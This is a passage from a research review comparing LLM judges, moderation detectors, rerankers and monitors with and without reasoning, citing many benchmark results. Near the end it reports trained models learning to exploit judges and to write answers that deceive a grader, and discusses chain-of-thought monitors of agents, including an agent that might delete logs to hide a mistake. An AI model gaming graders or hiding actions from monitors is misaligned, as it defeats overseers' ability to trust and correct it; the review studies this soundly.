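Reasoning helped more with custom policies, where a detector has to apply the rule it is given and can't rely on the kinds of harm it learned in training. On standard benchmarks, one sentence of about 15 tokens did as well as a full explanation of about 300. The model trained both with and without reasoning did better than the label-only model even when its reasoning was turned off. Explanations can therefore be useful in training even if the detector never writes them once deployed.

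In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a newer model from Google's Gemma 4 family. Turning reasoning on raised F1 from 89.8 to 90.0 on standard benchmarks and from 86.6 to 88.2 on unseen policies. But when they tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI detector with adjustable reasoning effort, its average on the standard benchmarks fell from 91.2 at low effort to 82.8 at high effort. A drop that large could reflect unfinished or badly formatted answers as well as poor judgment.

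All the models in these training comparisons are small, and a larger model might make better use of its reasoning. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested two much larger general-purpose models, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.1, with thinking on and off. The models had to find every violation in posts that often broke several rules at once, and both did worse on nearly every measure with thinking on. DeepSeek's F1, averaged so that rare violations counted as much as common ones, fell from 0.57 to 0.47, while its response time rose from 10 to 70 seconds. When the rules changed from one setting to another, thinking brought only small and inconsistent gains, which is less encouraging than the results on custom policies. DeepSeek-v3.1 was also one of three models that supplied the benchmark's labels, which may have favored whichever mode it used for labeling.

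Wrong labels in the tests make small score differences hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues asked three people to re-examine items that GuardReasoner had apparently misjudged. With corrected labels, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.09 to 89.92. This rise probably overstates the problem, because the reviewers saw the model's explanations and checked only its supposed errors. But if even a quarter of it reflects real labeling errors, those errors shift scores by more than two points, while the gaps between reasoning and direct judgment on standard benchmarks are mostly below one point.

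## Grading and ranking text: what happens to fine distinctions

A moderation model mostly has to decide whether each message is allowed. Graders and search engines have to make finer distinctions, such as which of two good answers is better or which of thirty relevant pages should come first. A judge can classify every item correctly and still rank them in the wrong order.

### The mean and the mode

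A judge normally prints the mode of its score distribution. The mean takes the other scores into account too, weighting each score s by its probability P(s):

mean = Σ s · P(s)

Suppose a judge grades two answers and assigns these probabilities.

| Answer | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 |

Both answers have a mode of 7, but A's mean is 0.8 points higher. If the judge reasons first and concludes that each answer deserves a 7, nearly all the probability moves to 7 for both. Both means are then about 7, so the 0.8-point difference disappears.

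*TrustJudge* (2025) explains that many different distributions share the same mode, so a system that keeps only the mode treats them all as the same judgment. The mean separates most of them, but a judge that is sure of a 7 has the same mean as one split evenly between 5 and 9. In practice, the mean usually does better than the mode. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) compared ways of extracting a score across a range of judges and datasets, and found that scores using the whole distribution usually beat the single most likely score.

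### Grading with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues had judges grade answers separately and checked whether the better answer in each pair got the higher grade. When they used the mean as the grade, judging without reasoning did better than judging with it in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 79.3 without reasoning and 72.7 with it.

Reasoning also narrowed the score distributions. GPT-4o's spread fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on the measure Wang and colleagues used. This makes the mean less useful, because it is nearly the same as the mode when there is almost no spread. The lost spread may not explain all of Llama's decline, though, since reasoning can also lead a judge to the wrong grade.

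The main exception was small models choosing between two answers shown together. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, removing reasoning lowered the score of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, from 75.4 to 33.4. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score this low suggests something went wrong when the model had to answer directly. Part of the reason may be that Prometheus was trained to write feedback before its verdict.

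Wang and colleagues used only one prompt for each setting, so some of these differences could come from the wording. Their judges are also 2024-era models, and later tests have had mixed results.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, and found them more accurate with thinking on. Giving a non-thinking judge seven solved examples in its prompt took 4.5 times as much compute as thinking and raised accuracy by 4.5 points, less than half the gain from thinking. So small models still seem to need reasoning for this kind of task.

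Stronger models seem to depend less on explaining their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the consistency of judges' verdicts, not their accuracy. Telling judges to skip the explanation generally made them less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly.

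Neither of these studies examined the mean of a score distribution, so they don't contradict the 30 wins out of 40. The loss of spread persists in newer models. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b. They describe the probabilities that follow a chain of thought as "sharply peaked" on one verdict, and they counted verdicts instead of using the probabilities.

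### Ordering search results

Search engines often work in two stages. A fast method picks out perhaps a hundred candidate passages, and a slower model called a reranker puts them in order. A pointwise reranker reads the query with one passage at a time and answers "true" (relevant) or "false". The passage's score is the share of probability the reranker puts on "true", just as a safety detector's score is the share it puts on "unsafe". The search engine then sorts the passages by score.

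The usual measure of a ranking is NDCG@10. Human assessors give each passage a relevance grade. Each passage in the top ten contributes its grade divided by log₂(position + 1), so the first places count most. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the best possible order, usually multiplied by 100.

Suppose only two passages are relevant, with grades of 3 and 2. In the right order they contribute 3/1 + 2/1.58 = 4.26. In the wrong order they contribute 2/1 + 3/1.58 = 3.89, which gives an NDCG of 91. A reranker could therefore correctly label both as relevant and still lose nine points.

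Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, tested whether reasoning improves this order. They used about 386,000 training examples, each containing a query, a passage, a chain of thought written by DeepSeek-R1 and a label. For each of three sizes of Qwen2.5, they trained one copy on the full examples and another on the same examples with the reasoning removed. They also tested the reasoning copy with its reasoning disabled, by filling in its thinking section with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so it had to give its label next.

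The rerankers ordered 100 passages per query. The MS MARCO tests use the same kind of web search queries as the training data. BRIGHT is designed to require reasoning to find the relevant passages, and its questions come from fields such as biology, coding and mathematics.

| Test and model size | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning | Trained with reasoning, then disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
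| MS MARCO, 1.5B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| MS MARCO, 3B | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| MS MARCO, 7B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| BRIGHT, 1.5B | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| BRIGHT, 3B | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| BRIGHT, 7B | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The copy trained without reasoning ranked better at every size, by roughly 4 to 5 points on MS MARCO and 1 to 3 on BRIGHT. However, the two smaller reasoning models did better on BRIGHT's psychology, Stack Overflow and competition mathematics questions, and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did better only on competition mathematics.

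The BRIGHT results for the smaller models call for some caution. The first-stage search, helped by queries that GPT-4 had expanded with its own reasoning, scored 27.0 before reranking. The 1.5B and 3B rerankers made its ranking worse whether or not they reasoned. Only the 7B models improved it, and the one that reasoned did so by less than a point.

### Worse at classifying, better at ranking

Turning off the 7B model's reasoning raised its ranking score by 1.4 points on MS MARCO and 3.0 on BRIGHT, even though the model had learned to always reason first. But its yes-or-no labels generally got worse. On DL19, one of the five MS MARCO test sets, the share of "true" labels that were correct fell from 65.9% to 60.2%, and F1 fell from 73.2 to 70.2. F1 also fell on three of the other four sets.

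These results are compatible because classification depends on a threshold and ranking does not. With reasoning disabled, the model scored too many passages above 0.5, which made it a worse classifier. Those extra passages don't hurt the ranking as long as better passages score even higher.

Disabling reasoning improved the order because the model gave more intermediate scores. With reasoning, it scored 29% of the DL19 passages above 0.9 and nearly all the others below 0.1. Without reasoning, 21.4% of its scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, which let it rank a partly relevant passage below a fully relevant one.

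Jedidi and colleagues give an example in which the query asks how to help a jammed finger. The passage compares jammed and broken fingers and mentions in passing that a splint can treat either. In its reasoning, the model correctly judged the passage "somewhat relevant" and noted that it left out other treatments. But the model had only two labels to choose from, so it chose "true", and the score of 0.999 didn't reflect the partial relevance. With reasoning disabled, the same model scored the passage 0.810, and the model trained without reasoning scored it 0.374.

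But more middling scores don't guarantee a better ranking. The model trained without reasoning put only 11.4% of its scores between 0.1 and 0.9, about half as many as the model with reasoning disabled, and it ranked better on both tests. It was also the best classifier of the three, with the highest F1 on all five MS MARCO sets, so its advantage comes partly from better labels and partly from better ordering.

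Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on Qwen3 in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*. On BRIGHT, pointwise rerankers trained without reasoning beat those trained with it by 9.0 points at 4 billion parameters and 6.1 at 8 billion. On BEIR, a broader set of search tests, the gaps were 5.3 and 4.3 points.

The reranker was also less well calibrated with reasoning, meaning that its scores matched actual frequencies less closely. If a reranker is well calibrated, about 90% of the passages it scores around 0.9 should be relevant. The average mismatch was 0.106 without reasoning and 0.141 with it, because the reasoning model was too confident.

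Lu and colleagues found that reasoning improved classification. Their results seem to conflict with those of Jedidi and colleagues mainly because the two studies used different measures. Lu and colleagues averaged accuracy on relevant passages and accuracy on irrelevant ones, with equal weight. On MS MARCO, reasoning raised the 8B model's recall from 25.5% to 35.9% but also raised its false positive rate from 5.8% to 14.5%. In a pool of 10 relevant and 90 irrelevant passages, the direct model would label about 3 relevant and 5 irrelevant passages "true", and the reasoning model about 4 and 13. Both studies found that reasoning makes a reranker label passages "true" too readily, and this matters most when irrelevant passages outnumber relevant ones.

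### Larger models and finer labels

In *Beyond Polarization*, the newest of these studies, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the reasoning rerankers. They trained seven Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters and tested each on DL19, DL20 and BRIGHT. Direct scoring beat models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 20 of 21 comparisons, and in all three tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Longer explanations from Gemini 3 Pro, which human reviewers preferred 70% of the time, did not remove the gap.

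Without special training, the results depended more on the model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.3 on BRIGHT with reasoning and 11.1 without it, and the smallest Qwen3 model couldn't follow the instruction to answer directly. But Qwen3-32B scored 58.5 on DL19 with reasoning and 67.7 without it.

Chen and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels. The reasoning models matched or beat direct scoring on classification accuracy in eight of nine cases, but still produced worse rankings in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. The smallest of these gaps could be chance, because the 14B direct model's DL19 scores had a standard deviation of 1.74 points across three training runs.

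Another fix replaced the yes-or-no labels with grades from 0 to 4. The final score combined the mean grade with the probability of "true", so a partly relevant passage could get a middling score. Both kinds of model improved, but direct scoring stayed ahead. The gap shrank at all three model sizes on DL19 and DL20, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the finer labels failed to narrow it. For the 8B model on DL20, it fell from 11.8 points to 2.0. Yes-or-no labels therefore seem to cause a good part of the problem.

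Their own explanation is that a model's internal state can represent many degrees of relevance, but much of this detail is lost when the model puts its assessment into words. Classification only requires deciding which side of the threshold a passage falls on, while ranking depends on the lost detail. This is plausible, but the model still has the query and the passage in its input when it gives its label, so it could in principle recover the detail from them.

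To test the explanation, the team trained Qwen3-8B to give its label both before and after its reasoning. The two labels always matched, but ranking by the first scored 72.7 on DL19, compared with 68.2 for the second. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the reasoning in between. However, the model could also have copied its first label, which would make the second look certain whatever the reasoning contained. The result still suggests taking the score first and asking for the explanation afterward when a written explanation is needed.

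Reasoning does less damage when a model ranks a whole list at once. A listwise reranker writes out the order directly, so the ranking doesn't depend on the probability of a label. Lu and colleagues found that listwise models that answered directly beat those that reasoned first by only 0.3 to 1.9 points. Reasoning improved the fit to the training examples but not to new queries. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) likewise found that longer reasoning did not substantially improve listwise rankings.

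### Averaging several chains

When a reranker writes only one chain of thought, an early mistake can carry through to the final ranking, so *Think Thrice Before Reranking* (2026) proposes combining several chains. If the chains lead to different verdicts, averaging those verdicts should recover some of the uncertainty that a single chain leaves out.

Jedidi and colleagues sampled eight reasoning chains for each passage from their 7B reasoning model and averaged the scores. The share of DL19 scores between 0.1 and 0.9 rose from almost nothing to 20%. The ranking score rose from 57.4 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT.

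Averaging therefore restored the spread but only some of the ranking quality. The model trained without reasoning still led by 3.2 points on MS MARCO and 0.3 on BRIGHT. Averaging over eight chains of thought scored about the same as disabling the reasoning altogether, which had given 58.8 on MS MARCO and 30.8 on BRIGHT.

The average is also coarse, because if every chain ends near 0 or 1, eight chains can produce only about nine different scores. The passage about the jammed finger averaged 0.877, which is roughly what seven "true" verdicts and one "false" would give. Any other passage with the same split would get almost the same score.

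How a system combines the verdicts matters too. Dadkhahi and colleagues asked thinking judges to compare two answers several times, allowing ties. A majority vote treats a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split as the same result. Their method keeps the margin. With a votes for the first answer and b for the second, it calculates

m = ½ · ln((a + 1) / (b + 1))

which is 0.09 for 5–4 and 1.15 for 9–0. The method then gives the three possible results (first answer better, tie, second answer better) probabilities in proportion to e^(βm), e^η and e^(−βm). A small set of labeled examples determines β and η, and η also depends on how many of the votes were ties.

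With invented values of β = 1 and η = 0, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss for the leading side are 36%, 33% and 30% for the 5–4 split, and 71%, 22% and 7% for the 9–0 split. Picking the wrong winner counts as an error of 2, and confusing a tie with a win counts as 1. A tie therefore has the lowest expected error for the 5–4 split, and a win has the lowest for the 9–0 split.

On each of six tasks from RewardBench 2, increasing the number of samples from 4 to 12 with Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced this method's average error but raised that of majority voting. On factual questions, for example, this method's error fell from 0.487 to 0.451, while majority voting's rose from 0.615 to 0.647. On most tasks, using more than about 12 samples brought little further improvement.

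Part of the method's advantage is that it learns from the labeled examples how common ties are. In the factual set, 53% of the pairs were ties, but majority voting declared a tie only about 6% of the time. The judges had thinking turned on in every run, so the experiment shows how to combine reasoned verdicts but not whether direct verdicts would have been better.

Averaging many runs can make a ranking stable. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two gpt-oss models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10, grading each solution 64 times. The average grades ranked the solutions in nearly the same order under three different prompts, with rank correlations above 0.9. The gpt-oss models used most of the scale, but Qwen judges gave most solutions a grade near 10. Averaging can do little to separate solutions when a judge gives nearly all of them the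 top grade on every run.

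## Easy and hard items: comparing answers and grading translations

Reasoning helps judges little on easy items, but it rarely hurts them much there either, and it also makes them get some hard items wrong that they would otherwise have judged correctly. A service that judged easy items quickly and saved reasoning for the hard ones would therefore still lose some correct verdicts. This evidence only partly supports the popular explanation that reasoning hurts some judges because they overthink simple items. On that account, a judge can see at once when one answer is plainly better, and long deliberation only adds chances to go wrong.

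### When reasoning changes the verdict

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges on paired answers from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped the judges most on mathematics and coding, and little on safety and knowledge. Overall accuracy still rose at every model size, from 70.0% to 78.4% with 1.7 billion parameters, from 82.0% to 86.5% with 4 billion and from 82.2% to 87.9% with 8 billion. The judges without reasoning still wrote a short explanation before each verdict, so the experiment compares a little reasoning with a lot.

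Individual cases suggest why the subjects differ. Reasoning helped when the verdict depended on checking something. In one mathematics problem, the judge had to know how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, so the answer is 8. Without reasoning, the judge preferred an answer that had miscounted the 49, because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge worked out the answer itself and chose correctly.

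Reasoning made no difference when the better answer was obvious. For example, when one answer attributed Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, the judge chose correctly with and without reasoning.

In other cases, reasoning brought in considerations that had little to do with the choice. In one multiple-choice medical question, one option was about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. Without reasoning, the judge correctly preferred the answer that chose a different option. With reasoning, it treated the question as mainly about vibration, faulted the better answer for not explaining why a 128 Hz fork is preferable to a 256 Hz one, and switched to the wrong answer.

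This last case is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks. The quick judge praised the more detailed answer, as it had in the mathematics problem, and this time that answer happened to be right. The reasoning judge may also have failed because it didn't know the medicine.

Zhang and colleagues describe the areas where reasoning adds little as simpler evaluations. That fits the question about Mars, but not JudgeBench's knowledge questions, which are college-level and have up to ten options. Reasoning can help a model work out how many times 7 divides a product, but it does little for these hard questions because a model can't deduce a medical fact it never learned.

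### Easy for one judge, hard for another

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* also tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench and reported results by difficulty as well as subject. One set contains ordinary chat questions, and a harder one includes pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The table gives accuracy without and with reasoning.

| RewardBench category | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
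|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 64.0% / 83.0% | 86.5% / 93.0% | 95.1% / 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% / 46.6% | 46.6% / 60.1% | 60.1% / 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% / 48.1% | 71.6% / 71.7% | 84.2% / 87.7% |
| Mathematics and coding | 51.5% / 70.3% | 65.8% / 86.9% | 77.1% / 96.1% |

Averaged over the four categories, reasoning added about ten points at every model size, but the categories that gained most differed by size. The smallest model gained 19 points on easy chat and only 2 on hard chat, while the largest gained 1 point on easy chat and 19 on hard chat. The "easy" set was difficult for the smallest model, and the hard set was too difficult for it even with reasoning. Guessing would score about 50%, and the smallest model fell below that on hard chat partly because 7% of its reasoned replies contained no usable verdict. Whether reasoning helps therefore depends on how hard an item is for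 the particular judge, and a single label such as "easy" or "hard" doesn't fit every model.

Safety doesn't fit this pattern, since reasoning barely helped there even when the judge had plenty of room to improve. A written rubric helped much more. With the rubric and no reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 95.3% accuracy on safety, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. The rubric described a proper refusal and warned against refusing harmless requests, so the judge's accuracy was apparently limited more by missing criteria than by a lack of reasoning. The published results don't include a judge that used both the rubric and reasoning.

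The study also counted the items that the 4-billion-parameter model got right in only one of the two modes. This count is the most direct test of whether the harm occurs on easy items.

| Category | Right only with reasoning | Right only without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Hard chat | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| Safety | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Mathematics and coding | 16.6% | 1.7% |

Reasoning turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones on hard chat than on easy chat. But on easy chat, the judge had so few mistakes to correct that the corrections barely made up for the new errors. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the judges sampled their replies at random and would have changed a few verdicts if run twice in the same mode.

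Reasoning also helped the same model in other languages, though slightly less than in English. On a sample of RewardBench translated into 23 languages, its average accuracy across four equally weighted categories rose from 75.57% to 84.45%. Accuracy rose by 20.3 points in mathematics and coding, which accounts for more than half of the gain, by 10.9 points in hard chat and by 4.4 points in safety. Accuracy on easy chat went from 93.95% to 93.85%, falling in 12 languages and rising in 10, about what one would expect if reasoning had no effect there.

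### Does the judge agree with itself?

A judge can also be unreliable in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares six answers in all 15 possible pairs and sees each pair in both orders.

One test measures the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is reversed. The other counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever order it sees them in. It passes the order test on every pair, but no ranking fits all three preferences. Reversing its preference between C and A would make a ranking possible. The judge expressed that preference twice, once in each order, so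 its score on the second test is 2.

Each question has an easy and a hard set of six answers. Six models of very different ability each wrote one answer in the easy set. A single model wrote the whole hard set, so those answers differ only subtly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge tested, failed the order test on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. When different people saw the two orders, their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

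As the previous section described, removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on the easy set, and the few models that held steady or improved without one did so on the hard set. If judges overthought easy items, removing the explanation should have helped most on the easy set. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b also made it more consistent, though the reported effect of deeper reasoning was minor. Having the judge write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair helped more. It reduced failures of the order test by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%, probably because it kept the judge from changing its criteria between pairs.

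A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always picked the longer answer would pass both tests. Across thirteen models, the less consistent judges tended to make more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But a pattern across models may not hold when reasoning is switched on or off in a single model.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy and also raised the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were reordered, from 83.4% to 91.3%. In another test, a model padded the worse answer with extra words, and the judge kept its original verdict 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it. The mathematics problem about the number 7 shows how reasoning can help, since a judge that checks the answers has less need to rely on how thorough they look.

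### More reasoning on mathematical solutions

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for longer reasoning, reporting that judges improve steadily as they write more of it. Its main test, ProcessBench, contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, with an average of 7.56 steps each. The judge has to find the first step that contains an error, if there is one.

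Kim and colleagues increased the reasoning in two ways. The judge either read the whole solution eight times and took a majority vote, or examined each step separately. Both methods use about the same amount of compute, since there are about eight steps. They also combined the two by taking a majority vote on each step. The table gives F1 scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with no special training as a judge. The problem sets run from grade-school mathematics on the left to olympiad level on the right. The last row gives scores for a specially trained judge that is more than twice as large and writes no reasoning.

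| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, once | 83.9 | 78.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Whole solution, eight votes | 82.2 | 80.4 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| Each step separately | 80.3 | 82.2 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| Each step separately, with votes | 86.6 | 85.4 | 78.9 | 80.3 |
| Trained 72B judge, no reasoning | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |

On the three harder sets, each method that used more reasoning beat a single reading. On the easiest, examining each step separately lowered the judge's score by 3.6 points. This looks like overthinking, possibly because false alarms add up across steps. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps will find a supposed error in about 15% of correct eight-step solutions. Voting on each step should remove many of these false alarms, and the score did recover to 86.6 when the judge voted.

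However, QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, rose from 79.5 to 81.5 on the same easy set when it examined each step. So "steadily" describes the averages well, but not every model on every set. The trained judge also did slightly better than the reasoning model on the easiest problems, whichever method the reasoning model used, but fell well behind the reasoning model's best method on the hardest. The two models differ in size and training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these gaps.

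Kim and colleagues then used judges to pick the best of several attempted answers, mostly in mathematics and coding. With about the same computation, a system could generate 64 attempts and judge them directly, or generate 8 and judge them with reasoning. The second option scored 4.3 to 6.6 points higher. In coding, the direct judges often did worse with more attempts to choose from, because they had more chances to pick a wrong answer that happened to score well.

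### Marking errors in translations

Translation is a useful contrast because there is usually no single right answer to work out. Professional graders often use a system called MQM, in which they mark each error in a translation and rate its severity. A minor error typically takes off 1 point, or 0.1 for some fluency errors such as punctuation. A major error takes off 5, and a critical one, such as text that is not a translation at all, takes off 25. A translation with one major error and two 1-point minor errors scores −7.

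Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, asked four reasoning models to mark errors in this way, and a program then added up the penalties. Human experts had already graded the translations, which were from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Changing the penalties to 3, 2 and 1 points made little difference to how well the models agreed with the experts, because agreement depends mostly on the order of the scores.

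Reasoning models were not reliably better at this than ordinary ones. Those with an ordinary counterpart did worse than that counterpart in nearly half of the settings. The two kinds of model differ in training, so this comparison is less controlled than switching reasoning on and off in one model.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models overthink easier translations, but their data support a narrower claim, that the typical length of the reasoning was about the same for easy and hard translations. Length did vary for translations that the experts had rated very high or very low, where the models wrote more when their verdict agreed with the experts and less when it didn't. These should have been the clearest cases, so if the models were overthinking, longer reasoning should have gone with worse verdicts, not better ones. This doesn't prove that the extra length helped.

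Zhan and colleagues also found a problem with the models' scores, which they call overestimation. In the clearest case they describe, the models overestimated the errors rather than the quality, finding fault with translations that the experts had considered free of mistakes. A judge told to look for errors and allowed to reason at length may well find some that aren't there. The same risk arises when a judge checks a mathematical solution step by step.

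To correct this, the team took 11,960 translations that experts had already marked and turned each set of marks into a short reasoning text that listed the critical, major and minor errors and then added up the score. After training on these examples, the models wrote about 35 times less reasoning and agreed more closely with human graders. On a measure that averages agreement about whole translation systems and about individual translations, QwQ-32B improved from 68.3 to 72.2, and the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 61.1 to 69.8. Grading 1,000 English–German translations with the larger model took 40 seconds instead of 12 minutes.

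Shorter reasoning can't be credited with all of this, because the training also showed the models thousands of human grades. The experiment had no version that learned from the same grades while reasoning at length, or without reasoning at all. Before training, the two smallest models had identical accuracy on individual translations with every prompt, probably because their scores held so little information that treating every pair as a tie worked best. They had a lot to learn about grading, not just about keeping their reasoning short. xCOMET, a dedicated grading model that writes no reasoning, scored 71.9 on the same measure, almost level with the retrained QwQ-32B.

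### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over different mixtures of items. Based on the multilingual results for Qwen3-4B, if a service's comparisons were 90% easy chat and 10% mathematics or coding, reasoning would raise accuracy from 91.9% to 93.8%. That is a gain of about 2 points instead of 9, and all of it would come from the mathematics and coding items. Zhang and colleagues therefore built RACER, which decides for each item whether to use reasoning.

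The studies also measure the extra computation differently. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning used about six times as many tokens for the 4-billion-parameter model, while *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Much of the gap probably arises because the second figure includes reading the question and both answers, which takes the same amount of computation with or without reasoning.

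Zhang and colleagues found that as judges got larger, a perfect choice between reasoning and not reasoning would have helped on fewer items, because larger judges were already more accurate without reasoning. But the actual gain from reasoning fell from 8.3 points for the smallest model to 4.5 for the middle one, then rose to 5.7 for the largest. A larger model has fewer easy mistakes left to correct, but it can also solve harder problems when it reasons.

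Training seems to explain more. Most of the results in favor of reasoning come from general-purpose models that had never been trained to judge. Na's moderation models and the search rerankers of Jedidi and colleagues had been trained on many labeled examples, and they did as well or better without reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested Qwen3 judges before and after training, measuring how closely they agreed with gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model, about the quality of answers. Before training, reasoning clearly helped every size except the smallest, which often skipped its reasoning even when it was on. After training, the difference was much smaller. A model that has seen enough graded examples can apparently recognize in one step much of what it would otherwise have to work out. The test may still favor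 reasoning somewhat, since gpt-oss-120b reasoned at length before grading.

Finally, the studies that favor reasoning mostly count correct or consistent verdicts. They don't measure recall at a strict limit on false alarms, or how finely a judge's scores separate good answers from slightly better ones, the two measures that reasoning hurt most in earlier sections. Qwen3-4B could gain nine points of accuracy from reasoning and still become a worse monitor at a 1% false positive rate.

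A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't predict how well it will work for training other models. When Liu, Yu and colleagues used their judges for this, the models trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit the judges' weaknesses. The models trained with reasoning judges got high scores from gpt-oss-120b too, but largely by learning to write answers that deceived it.

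## Judges and monitors that read another model's reasoning

In the experiments described so far, the judge wrote its own reasoning, but a judge can also read another model's. Most current models reason before they answer, and a developer can pass that reasoning to the judge along with the answer. If z is the reasoning behind an item x, a judge that answers directly gives P(v | x) without z and P(v | x, z) with it. A judge that also writes its own reasoning r gives P(v | x, z, r).

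Many monitors of AI agents are reasoning models that also read the agent's chain of thought, which can show what a command is for. An agent that deletes a log file may be freeing disk space or hiding a mistake, and the command looks the same either way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. But the chain of thought comes from the model being judged, and it may make a bad action or a wrong answer look justified.

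### Factual answers with and without their reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models answer short factual questions and asked judges whether they were certain each answer was correct. The judges saw the answer either alone or with the reasoning that led to it, and gave direct verdicts. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted, calculated from the published rates.

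| Judge | Wrong answers by Qwen3-8B: answer only / with reasoning | Wrong answers by DeepSeek-V3.1: answer only / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% / 86% | 23% / 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% / 92% | 34% / 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% / 29% | 17% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% / 23% | 18% / 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% / 8% | 12% / 63% |

When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, its reasoning misled the two weak judges and helped two of the three strong ones. In one case, the model answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958. The correct year was 1957, which the model had mentioned and dismissed in its reasoning, and this gave a knowledgeable judge a reason to doubt the answer.

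Reading DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning made every judge much more likely to accept its wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when wrong, but did not test this. A strong judge therefore seems to benefit from reading the reasoning of a weaker model, but not that of a model about as capable as itself.

The strong judges also rejected more correct answers. Claude rejected 9% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers when it saw only the answer and 44% when it also saw the reasoning. Its overall accuracy still rose, from 75.8% to 84.0%, because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and the same error rates, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%.

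Weak judges can seem to improve when reading the reasoning makes them accept nearly every answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. When the same model judged those answers, reading the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, mainly because it then accepted 99% of them. It accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and 26 with it.

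A model's preference for its own work doesn't seem to explain this. On another set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them right after writing them. As a separate judge, it accepted 61.7% when it saw the reasoning and 53.7% when it didn't.

### Irrelevant and false sentences

To find out what judges respond to, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant general-knowledge sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. They then made some of these sentences false, for example by giving the Earth's orbit as 100 days.

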